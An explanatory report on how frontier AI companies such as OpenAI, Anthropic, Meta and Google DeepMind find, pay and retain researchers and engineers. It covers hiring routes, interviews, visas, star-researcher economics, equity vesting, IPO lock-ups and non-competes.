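# How frontier AI companies recruit and keep technical staff, and the ethics of concentrating talent in them

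## Who frontier labs hire and how they find them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These labs employ thousands of people, but only a few know how to build the largest models, and the labs compete hard for them. The competition raises ethical questions as well as commercial ones. Many recruits believe the technology could do enormous damage, and some take the job because they hope to make that damage less likely. Critics respond that these recruits are speeding up the development of a technology they consider dangerous.

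The labs' technical staff are the researchers and engineers who design, train, test and secure AI models. Nearly everything they do depends on compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. People in the field distinguish capabilities work from safety work. Capabilities work mainly makes models more powerful, for instance through a better training method. Safety work aims to make them less dangerous, for instance by testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The same project can do both. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it also produced chatbots that people wanted to use.

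### The jobs, and why experience is scarce

A research scientist traditionally proposes ideas and tests them in experiments. A research engineer builds the systems those experiments run on, including the software that splits a model across thousands of chips, the data, and the tools for diagnosing failed training runs. In practice the jobs overlap. *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page, says that "Engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering," and advises anyone with an engineering background to apply as an engineer. At OpenAI, technical employees at every level share the title "member of technical staff", according to two of the company's recruiters in OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025). An outsider therefore can't tell from the title whether someone designs training runs or maintains a product.

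Few people have experience of training the largest models because only a few companies train them. A frontier training run spreads one calculation across tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and many faults appear only at that scale. When Meta's engineers trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on 16,384 chips, they logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A doctoral student working with a dozen chips gets no experience of handling such faults, and universities can't afford runs of this size. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its spending on personnel, according to the stock-market filing summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even at a large company, the core group can be tiny. Meta's finance chief,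 Susan Li, said the team building its next generation of models had "a few dozen" people, according to Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025).

Frontier labs compete for the few people who have already built a frontier model, but they hire many more strong engineers and scientists who learn the rest on the job. Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, and that about half have doctorates.

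### Hiring routes

Founders and chief executives approach the most sought-after researchers themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote to candidates in 2025. In 2015 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, drew up a list of leading researchers with advice from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He took ten of them to a winery in Napa Valley and hired nine.

Frontier labs often recruit from competitors. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies "hiring from the same small pool of researchers". Its examples from 2026 include Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI; John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who left Google for Anthropic; and Lilian Weng, who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Weng had co-founded. Anthropic also recruited co-founders of OpenAI and xAI that year (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI,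 Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). Well-known work outside the labs can also attract an offer. OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw, a popular personal AI agent (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*).

The labs employ people to search for less famous candidates. Sarah Warkov, a "sourcer" at OpenAI, described tracking who joins which company, who is working on promising ideas and who has raised money, then persuading likely candidates to interview. Warkov also checks the results of Rubik's Cube competitions. Anthropic uses its model Claude to identify people worth approaching, but its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) rules out letting Claude make hiring decisions.

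There is less public evidence about referrals by current staff, but they probably matter a good deal, since much of a candidate's best work may be secret and only former colleagues can judge it. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and an Anthropic job advert describes the company's research as a continuation of the team's earlier work, including GPT-3, an early large language model. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios, though it is unclear from that figure how many were referred. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

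Doctoral programmes are another source. Of eleven prominent scientists Meta hired for its superintelligence lab in 2025, nearly all had doctorates from American universities. Established professors can join a company without resigning from their universities. Yann LeCun remained a professor at New York University while running Facebook's AI research from 2013, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford in 2017 to become chief scientist of Google's cloud business.

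Residencies and fellowships let a lab try people out. Google began a one-year residency in deep learning in 2016, and OpenAI later ran a six-month one for people from other fields. Anthropic does not offer internships but takes fellows for safety research. Leon Staff, an interview-coaching site and so not a strong source, cites one finalist's report that about 150 candidates completed all the interviews for an estimated 32 places. The site also estimates that 25 to 50 percent of fellows then receive full-time offers. If those numbers are roughly right, a fellowship is among the better ways for someone without contacts to get hired.

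A lab can also hire a whole team. In June 2025 Meta invested in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, along with some of his colleagues. Fortune (2025) called this combination "a standard playbook" among big technology companies. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the $14.3 billion investment as simply the price of Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation group. People who already work well together are more valuable than the same people hired separately, because long research projects depend on trust and shared knowledge.

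### From application to offer

Most applicants go through a more ordinary process, which OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes. The recruiting team typically takes a week to review a résumé. Warkov alone reviews more than 1,000 applicants a month for OpenAI's robotics group, and values projects that a candidate has completed with results more than any single credential. Those who pass have a call with a recruiter or the hiring manager about their experience, motivations and goals. They then take a skills test, which may be a shared coding session, a take-home project or a technical exam, and some roles require more than one. The final round usually consists of four to six hours of interviews with four to six people over one or two days. OpenAI promises a decision within a week and may ask for references. The waits between stages can add up to about a month.

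The tests lean towards programming. Harvard career services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) warns that the coding questions are very hard and that the interviews focus more on coding than research. Anthropic also uses live coding, during which candidates may look things up but may not use AI unless the interviewer allows it. A recruiter makes the offer, and Anthropic tells candidates to take their time deciding and to finish any other interviews first.

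Both companies ask candidates about mission. OpenAI wants people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI", and recommends that candidates read its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares this definition with others. Warkov said OpenAI wants recruits to be concerned about the safety of what it builds, and called this "a huge thing that we look for". Anthropic asks candidates to explain in writing on the application form why they want to work there, and tells them it values the answer highly, according to Design Gurus' *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?*, another coaching page.

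Such questions may not sort people well, because the expected answer is easy to learn and coaching sites teach it. Axios reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money. A company that selects for both concern about safety and belief in its mission may also turn away people whose concern has led them to doubt the mission.

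### How many people, and from where

Public headcounts cover all staff, so they overstate the number who build models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters relayed but could not verify. Google DeepMind had 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025). Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates 4,013 in March 2026, but it uses a different method, so the lower figure is not evidence that DeepMind shrank. Much of the growth is in commercial roles. In late May 2026, Leon Staff counted about 74 openings at Anthropic in sales and 69 in AI research and engineering.

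The work is also concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of Anthropic's staff live. OpenAI's British arm had an average of only 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A foreign researcher who wants to join one of these companies therefore usually needs permission to work in the United States.

Frontier labs hire many immigrants. Non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, and about 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad, according to Lawfare. All eleven of Meta's prominent recruits of 2025 were immigrants, mostly from India and China. Immigrants also helped found the labs. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) names Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba at OpenAI and Jack Clark at Anthropic.

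Visa records give a narrower measure. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 beneficiaries approved for the H-1B, a temporary American visa for specialised jobs, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That equals about 4 percent of its present workforce, but the count leaves out staff on other visas and immigrants who have since become permanent residents or citizens. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, while Google's fell by 64 percent, according to *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (Business Today, 2026). *AI and H-1B Visas* (NFAP, 2026) finds that at five of the largest technology companies, more than 80 percent of the certifications for new H-1B petitions in fiscal 2025 were for occupations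 connected to AI. That broad category includes software developers, who accounted for 60 percent of the certifications.

American immigration policy has become less welcoming. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, and in late October court orders were still blocking its collection while the government appealed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The administration has separately proposed a fee of $103,265. It also wants to end the 60-day period in which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job, which would make a quarrel with an employer much riskier for them. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* projected a 29 percent fall in student visas issued in 2025.

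Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that immigration changes could hurt its recruiting, and that its positions on AI policy might provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Staff may also leave a lab over its political statements. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

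### How the competition began

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Until then, companies had seen little reason to bid for specialists in the method. The next year Google bought the trio's small company and Facebook recruited Yann LeCun. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up. Companies could offer higher pay, more data and more compute than any university.

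OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly as a counterweight to Google, and Sutskever left Google to join it. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money for compute and staff. Disagreement over safety then split the company. Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, as InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* recounts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success turned a contest among a few research groups into a bidding war for researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares the market to a professional sports draft, with researchers moving quickly between rivals. DeepMind, once the leading destination for many of them, especially in Europe, has been losing people to other labs and start-ups. Meta bid the most aggressively in 2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, and offered some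 individuals hundreds of millions of dollars.

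## Why a few researchers are paid so much

Most technical staff at a frontier lab earn a small fraction of what Meta offered its most sought-after recruits. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, roughly estimates that a typical researcher at a frontier lab makes about $1 million a year and a star more than $30 million. A postdoctoral researcher at a university, who may have had similar training, makes around $50,000.

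### The superstar model

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation of such gaps in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), where he asked why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are nearly as good earn little. His model requires two conditions. First, reaching more customers must cost the seller little extra, as when millions of people play the same recording of a singer. Second, customers must find quantity a poor substitute for quality, so that two decent concerts don't make up for missing a great one.

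Earnings then rise faster than talent, because a better performer can both charge more and draw a larger audience. Suppose a singer is 1 percent better than a rival, charges 1 percent more, and draws 10 percent more listeners. The singer's revenue is about 11 percent higher (1.01 × 1.10 = 1.111). A plumber who is 1 percent better gets no such boost, because a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. American wage data fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

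AI research seems to meet both conditions. The same few models serve around a billion people, so a small improvement reaches all of them at once. And a lab can't easily replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because its compute limits how many experiments it can run. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets useful results from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring another very good researcher adds little if both would learn from the same two experiments. But two with different strengths might together match the star, and the lab would then have less reason to pay a premium.

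Economists also disagree about how much better a star has to be. Rosen thought stars were more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their earnings suggested. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) contrasts this with Adler's 1985 argument that stars can emerge among equally talented artists because audiences like to follow someone other people already know. Reputation could work similarly in AI hiring. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, as Epoch AI concedes, so labs may bid for researchers whose names are on famous papers. Earning a hundred times more than a colleague is therefore weak evidence that a researcher is a hundred times more able.

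### How a researcher's value grows with compute

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1 percent less. That saves the lab $100 million that year. If the lab doubles its compute spending, the same idea saves $200 million a year with no further work from the researcher.

Actual spending already exceeds the example. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One percent of its annual spending was about $4 million in 2023 and about $400 million at the 2026 rate of close to $40 billion a year. By this arithmetic, an equally good idea became about ninety times as valuable in three years. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, 1 percent of which is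 $500 million.

A lab would probably use the saving to train a larger model or run more experiments. When chips are scarce, the extra capacity may be worth more than the cash.

Senior researchers also choose which experiments a lab runs. According to Epoch AI, experiments use most of a lab's compute. If a research lead directs $500 million of experiments a year and wastes 10 percent less of that budget than the next-best candidate would, the lab saves $50 million. Some inventions also bring larger gains as training runs grow. One example is the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Labs with the most compute gain more from such inventions and can afford to pay more for them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with less compute, although lower wages in China presumably explain part of the difference.

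High pay also looks more affordable when compared with spending on hardware. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a newsletter article from the turn of 2026, argues that a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres might sensibly put a small percentage of that towards salaries. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for compute to run models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The example is therefore a simplification, because an idea that improves only training and research would have saved 1 percent of $4.1 billion, or $41 million, and would not have reduced the cost of serving customers.

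### What the example leaves out

A 1 percent saving is usually the work of several people. Someone proposes the method, others write the code, and others find out why it fails on ten thousand chips. If the lab paid the full $100 million to the person who had the idea, none of the saving would be left to pay the others.

The example also leaves out what would have happened without that person. If a colleague would have found the same method three months later, the researcher's contribution was three months of savings, or $25 million. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before, because they are all searching for the same undiscovered ideas. The model assumes researchers search independently, but a well-run team might divide up the work better.

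Ideas spread between labs because researchers publish, talk to friends and change jobs. Once every lab uses a method that saves compute, competition pushes them to pass the saving on to customers, which lowers what a lab should pay for a discovery. But because researchers take their knowledge with them when they move, a lab can be willing to pay more for someone who already knows a rival's discoveries, including which expensive experiments failed. Part of a star researcher's pay may therefore be for information, though a recruit's duty of confidentiality limits what the new employer can lawfully get.

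A company may also bid to weaken a competitor. Suppose a researcher would add $50 million to the bidder's profits, and the rival's loss would be worth another $50 million to the bidder. The bidder could rationally offer up to $100 million, though half of that would pay for harming the rival rather than for new research. Epoch AI compares the AI race to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Outsiders can't easily tell when this is the motive, since a company that simply needed the researcher might make the same offer.

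A researcher's value to a lab sets the most the lab should pay, but actual pay also depends on competition. If only one lab could use the researcher's skills, it could offer slightly more than the person's next-best job pays. When several labs compete, the researcher can get roughly what the second-highest bidder would pay. Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign could therefore raise pay across the industry even if researchers' skills had not improved.

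### What most staff earn

Pay was rising long before that campaign. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* traces the increase from 2014, when DeepMind's staffing costs were around $345,000 per employee. Top pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023.

Job adverts understate current pay. California requires most employers to post a salary range, but the range can leave out bonuses and equity, the ownership stake in the company that staff receive as part of their pay. At a frontier lab, equity can be worth more than the salary. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million for an ordinary researcher includes equity and is based on pay that mid-level OpenAI researchers reported on the website Levels.fyi.

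OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That comes to roughly $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the average at about 34 times the typical figure for major technology companies before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. OpenAI's stock pay equalled 46 percent of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent for 18 technology companies.

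A few very large grants can pull an average far above what an ordinary engineer receives, and this one covers all of OpenAI's staff, not only the technical ones. It also includes shares in a private company, which employees can't sell as freely as shares in Google or Meta. Still, an average this high means that far more people at OpenAI are well paid than a few celebrities.

### Meta's offers in 2025

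Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and tried to recruit researchers from a wish list, sometimes bringing homemade soup to their houses. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a newsletter article from that summer, reported that Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, including ten from OpenAI.

The best-known figure came from Meta's competitor OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A signing bonus is paid for joining, on top of salary and equity. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that $100 million was the total compensation in some offers, not a signing bonus, and that only a few leadership roles were offered that much. Wired reported, without attribution, that the sum was one year's pay within a larger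 multi-year deal. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

Wired also reported packages worth up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, which is less than the supposed bonus alone. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such statements false and said the company's pay packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". None of the ten recruits from OpenAI had an offer of that size. Bloomberg reported a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models. At Apple, only the chief executive, Tim Cook, earned more, and the company declined to make a counter-offer.

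The largest figure is for an offer Meta made to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. The package could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Meta disputed the newspaper's description at the time. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

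Other outlets tend to leave out conditions like these when they repeat a story. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* says only that Tulloch's offer included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. The headline of 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) says that Zuckerberg spent 700 million yuan, about $100 million, to recruit the researcher Jiahui Yu, but the article says only that Yu was very likely among those who received such a package.

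Meta's packages combined a signing bonus, a salary and Meta stock. The stock usually depended on performance and could take more than four years to vest (become the employee's property), so anyone who left early could lose much of the headline amount. Some of the money replaced equity that recruits gave up at their old employers, so the actual raise was smaller than the total. But pay figures leave out what Meta spent on deals to bring people in. Besides investing in Scale AI, it paid more than $1 billion to buy out a venture fund run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined the new lab, according to Kan and colleagues.

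Less famous candidates also received large offers, and some turned them down. In June 2025 Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote that Meta was offering more than $2 million a year and still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*). This is thin evidence, because Das was passing on about three cases heard that week and Menlo had invested in Anthropic. But it fits Tulloch's first answer and the other reasons researchers give for choosing a lab.

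### What Meta got for the money

Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, after the company had spent billions on staff and equipment (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Muse Spark trailed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, according to Kan and colleagues. The core group, by then about 100 researchers, had trouble writing new training software and ended up using some code and data from Llama 4. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* found staff divided over the result. One former employee said the leaders had "set a pretty low bar", while Meta said it had built one of the industry's strongest research teams in under a year.

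Meta's later models did better. In September 2026 Muse Spark 1.3, then available only to Meta's partners, ranked third behind two Claude models on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). In October Meta announced Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it similar to leading OpenAI and Google models on traditional benchmarks and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

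That ranking did not hold when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October to use harder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Meta had recovered from Llama 4 but still trailed the leaders, with Muse Wonder scoring 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Meta's smaller Muse Ember was more competitive, matching Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

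It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the expensive recruits, because Meta was also investing in data and compute, which Kan and colleagues say a frontier model needs alongside talent. Over the same period, Meta was building five data-centre sites of at least a gigawatt each, and it assigned about 3,000 engineers to create training tasks for its models.

Several recruits soon left. Pang went to OpenAI after seven months. Yu left in August 2026, after about fourteen months, to found a company. Tulloch left in September, after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. One of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's compute team in April had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group. These departures don't prove that the hires were a waste, since Yu's team released Muse Spark along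 with image and video models, and a lab can keep using a method after its inventor leaves. Meta was also still attracting people, including Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, who arrived from OpenAI in August.

### Unequal pay inside a company

A very large offer to one researcher gives colleagues a reason to ask for more. After Meta's hiring, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward the most valued employees. In August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to its research and engineering teams, some worth several million dollars each, according to CTech, which cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also sped up vesting for new employees. Extra pay for existing staff can cost more than the original hires. If an outside bid of $100 million for one person leads an employer to pay 500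 others an extra $400,000 each to stay, the employer spends $200 million.

Paying in equity saves the company cash, but new shares reduce existing shareholders' percentage of the company. Those shareholders include earlier employees, who therefore bear some of the cost of retaining their better-paid colleagues. CTech reports that pay has added to OpenAI's operating losses and substantially diluted its shareholders.

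The effect on morale is harder to establish. Axios reports that frequent departures unsettle the employees who remain and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same few people. At Meta, the best-paid group worked in a separate area that required special badges, and staff from other teams occasionally tried to sneak in.

Pay gaps may do less damage when workers can see the reason for them. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza and colleagues hired Indian factory workers and paid some more than others on the same small team. The lower-paid workers produced less and missed more days, except when they could easily see that their better-paid colleagues were more productive. Factory workers doing simple tasks for a month are a poor guide to how millionaire AI researchers behave. But individual contributions to a large AI model are hard to see, so colleagues may doubt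 that a star researcher's work justifies the higher pay.

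## How equity and contracts make it costly to leave

Much of a researcher's pay at a frontier lab is equity that vests over time, so leaving early can cost them millions of dollars. Some staff also have contracts that limit where they can work next. Labs need to keep people through projects that last for years, but these arrangements can also keep someone in a job they have come to think is harmful.

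### From grant to cash

An employer first promises an employee equity through a grant, which may consist of stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy one share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant, so the employee profits only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, so it keeps some value even if the price falls.

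The employee then earns the grant by working, typically over four years. Most companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Usually, a new employee waits a year for the first 25 percent (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

Take an engineer who receives $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years with a one-year cliff. At $100 a share, that is 40,000 shares. The first 10,000 vest together at the end of the first year, and about 833 more vest each month after that. The cost of leaving depends on the date and on what has happened to the share price:

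| Engineer leaves after | Shares kept | Given up at $100 a share | Given up at $300 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | $4 million | $12 million |
| 12 months | 10,000 | $3 million | $9 million |
| 2 years | 20,000 | $2 million | $6 million |
| 3 years | 30,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 4 years | 40,000 | $0 | $0 |

The worst time to leave, financially, is just before the vesting cliff, when one more month of work is worth $1 million. The month after that is worth about $83,000.

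If the price triples, the engineer's equity pays $3 million a year instead of $1 million, even though the lab never decided to give a raise. A rival would have to offer $3 million a year in equity to match it. OpenAI's valuation may have risen by about this much. A share sale valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, and a funding round under discussion in November 2026 could value it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Each share will have gained less than that, because the company has issued new ones. If the price falls, the engineer has less reason to stay, and options can become worthless.

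Employers often grant new equity before earlier grants have fully vested, so an employee who leaves at any point gives up some unvested equity. For example, if an employee gets $1 million of equity every year, and each grant vests over four years, then after the first few years they always have between $1.5 million and $2.5 million still to vest.

Options in a private company can also make leaving expensive. Many American start-ups give departing employees 90 days to exercise vested options, which means buying the shares at a fixed price. When Anthropic listed, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At that price, exercising 100,000 options costs $291,000. The employee may also owe tax on the gain before finding a buyer for the shares.

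Staff can sell private shares when the company arranges a sale to investors. Otherwise, they usually wait for an initial public offering (IPO), when the company lists on a stock market. Even then, a lock-up agreement normally stops insiders from selling for a while, commonly 180 days. The lock-up gives staff no extra reason to stay, because people who resign keep their vested shares and can sell them on the same dates as former colleagues.

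### What the labs have changed since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff, the time new staff must work before any of their equity vests, from twelve months to six. That December, it told staff that it would abolish the cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) adds that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change in the summer. The headline is misleading, because equity at OpenAI still vests over time, but new staff no longer wait for the first portion.

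Abolishing the vesting cliff makes it easier for new employees to leave OpenAI in their first months, but it also helps OpenAI recruit from rivals. Someone who leaves another lab usually gives up unvested equity there, and a cliff at the new job adds the risk of getting no equity from that job either. OpenAI said the change would let new employees take risks "without fear of being let go" before receiving any equity, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The change presumably also protects an employee who questions a product launch in their fifth month. Walker, who writes for the equity-software company Carta, thinks ordinary start-ups are unlikely to follow.

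Retention bonuses give staff another reason to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The conditions matter as much as the amount, because a bonus makes leaving more expensive only if it has conditions, such as repayment by employees who leave within a year. Extra equity tends to keep people longest because it has its own vesting schedule.

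Company-run share sales mostly make it easier for staff to leave. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately before their company listed, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Someone who has already turned part of a grant into cash can more easily afford to lose the rest. But a company can restrict who takes part. OpenAI's sale was only for people who had held their shares for at least two years, which gave newer staff a reason to stay and wait for another one.

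Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, its employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026). Early employees pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is about half the workforce, a typical stake is probably closer to $10 million than to $44 million. The total also appears to include unvested equity, which employees would lose by leaving.

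Anthropic allowed some sales much earlier than the usual 180 days. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day allowance at 315 million shares, held by non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees. Those shares were worth about $31 billion at the day's closing price, though outsiders don't know how many the holders sold. More shares, including investors' shares, become available for sale in batches between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest follow in stages over the next year.

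The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic might let existing shareholders sell in the offering while imposing longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator in October, provided for existing holders to sell.

The listing makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave, since they can gradually sell the shares they have earned. It may make leaving harder for recent recruits. Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its employees have been there for less than two years. If they are on ordinary four-year schedules, they have vested less than half of their first grants, and they can now see every trading day what the unvested shares are worth. That value can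 also fall quickly. On the second day of trading, the shares closed at $88.30, down 9 percent from the first day's close of $97.17.

Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day of the listing. Two weeks later, it is too early to answer that question, because most of the stock is still under lock-up and many employees will want to see what they can sell it for.

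OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a listing. The company announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said only that he believed it would be ready in 2027. OpenAI has meanwhile been raising about $30 billion, partly to strengthen its finances in case the listing is delayed, Kitson reports.

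An expected stock market listing makes leaving beforehand less attractive. Axios reports that some researchers want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing. Someone who already has an unvested grant has the same reason to stay. A delay would prolong the effect, unless staff lost confidence that the listing would happen.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses of six to twelve months against some AI researchers in Britain, where it has its headquarters, and pays them their normal salaries while they do no work, according to Nolan. British employers also use "garden leave", which can feel much the same to the researcher. The departing employee stays on the payroll during the notice period but does not come to work.

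English courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A DeepMind researcher might therefore win a challenge to a twelve-month clause. But few people want to fight Google in court when starting a new job, so a clause can deter them even if a judge might reject it. In November 2025 the British government began consulting on possible reforms, including a limit on the length of non-competes and a ban.

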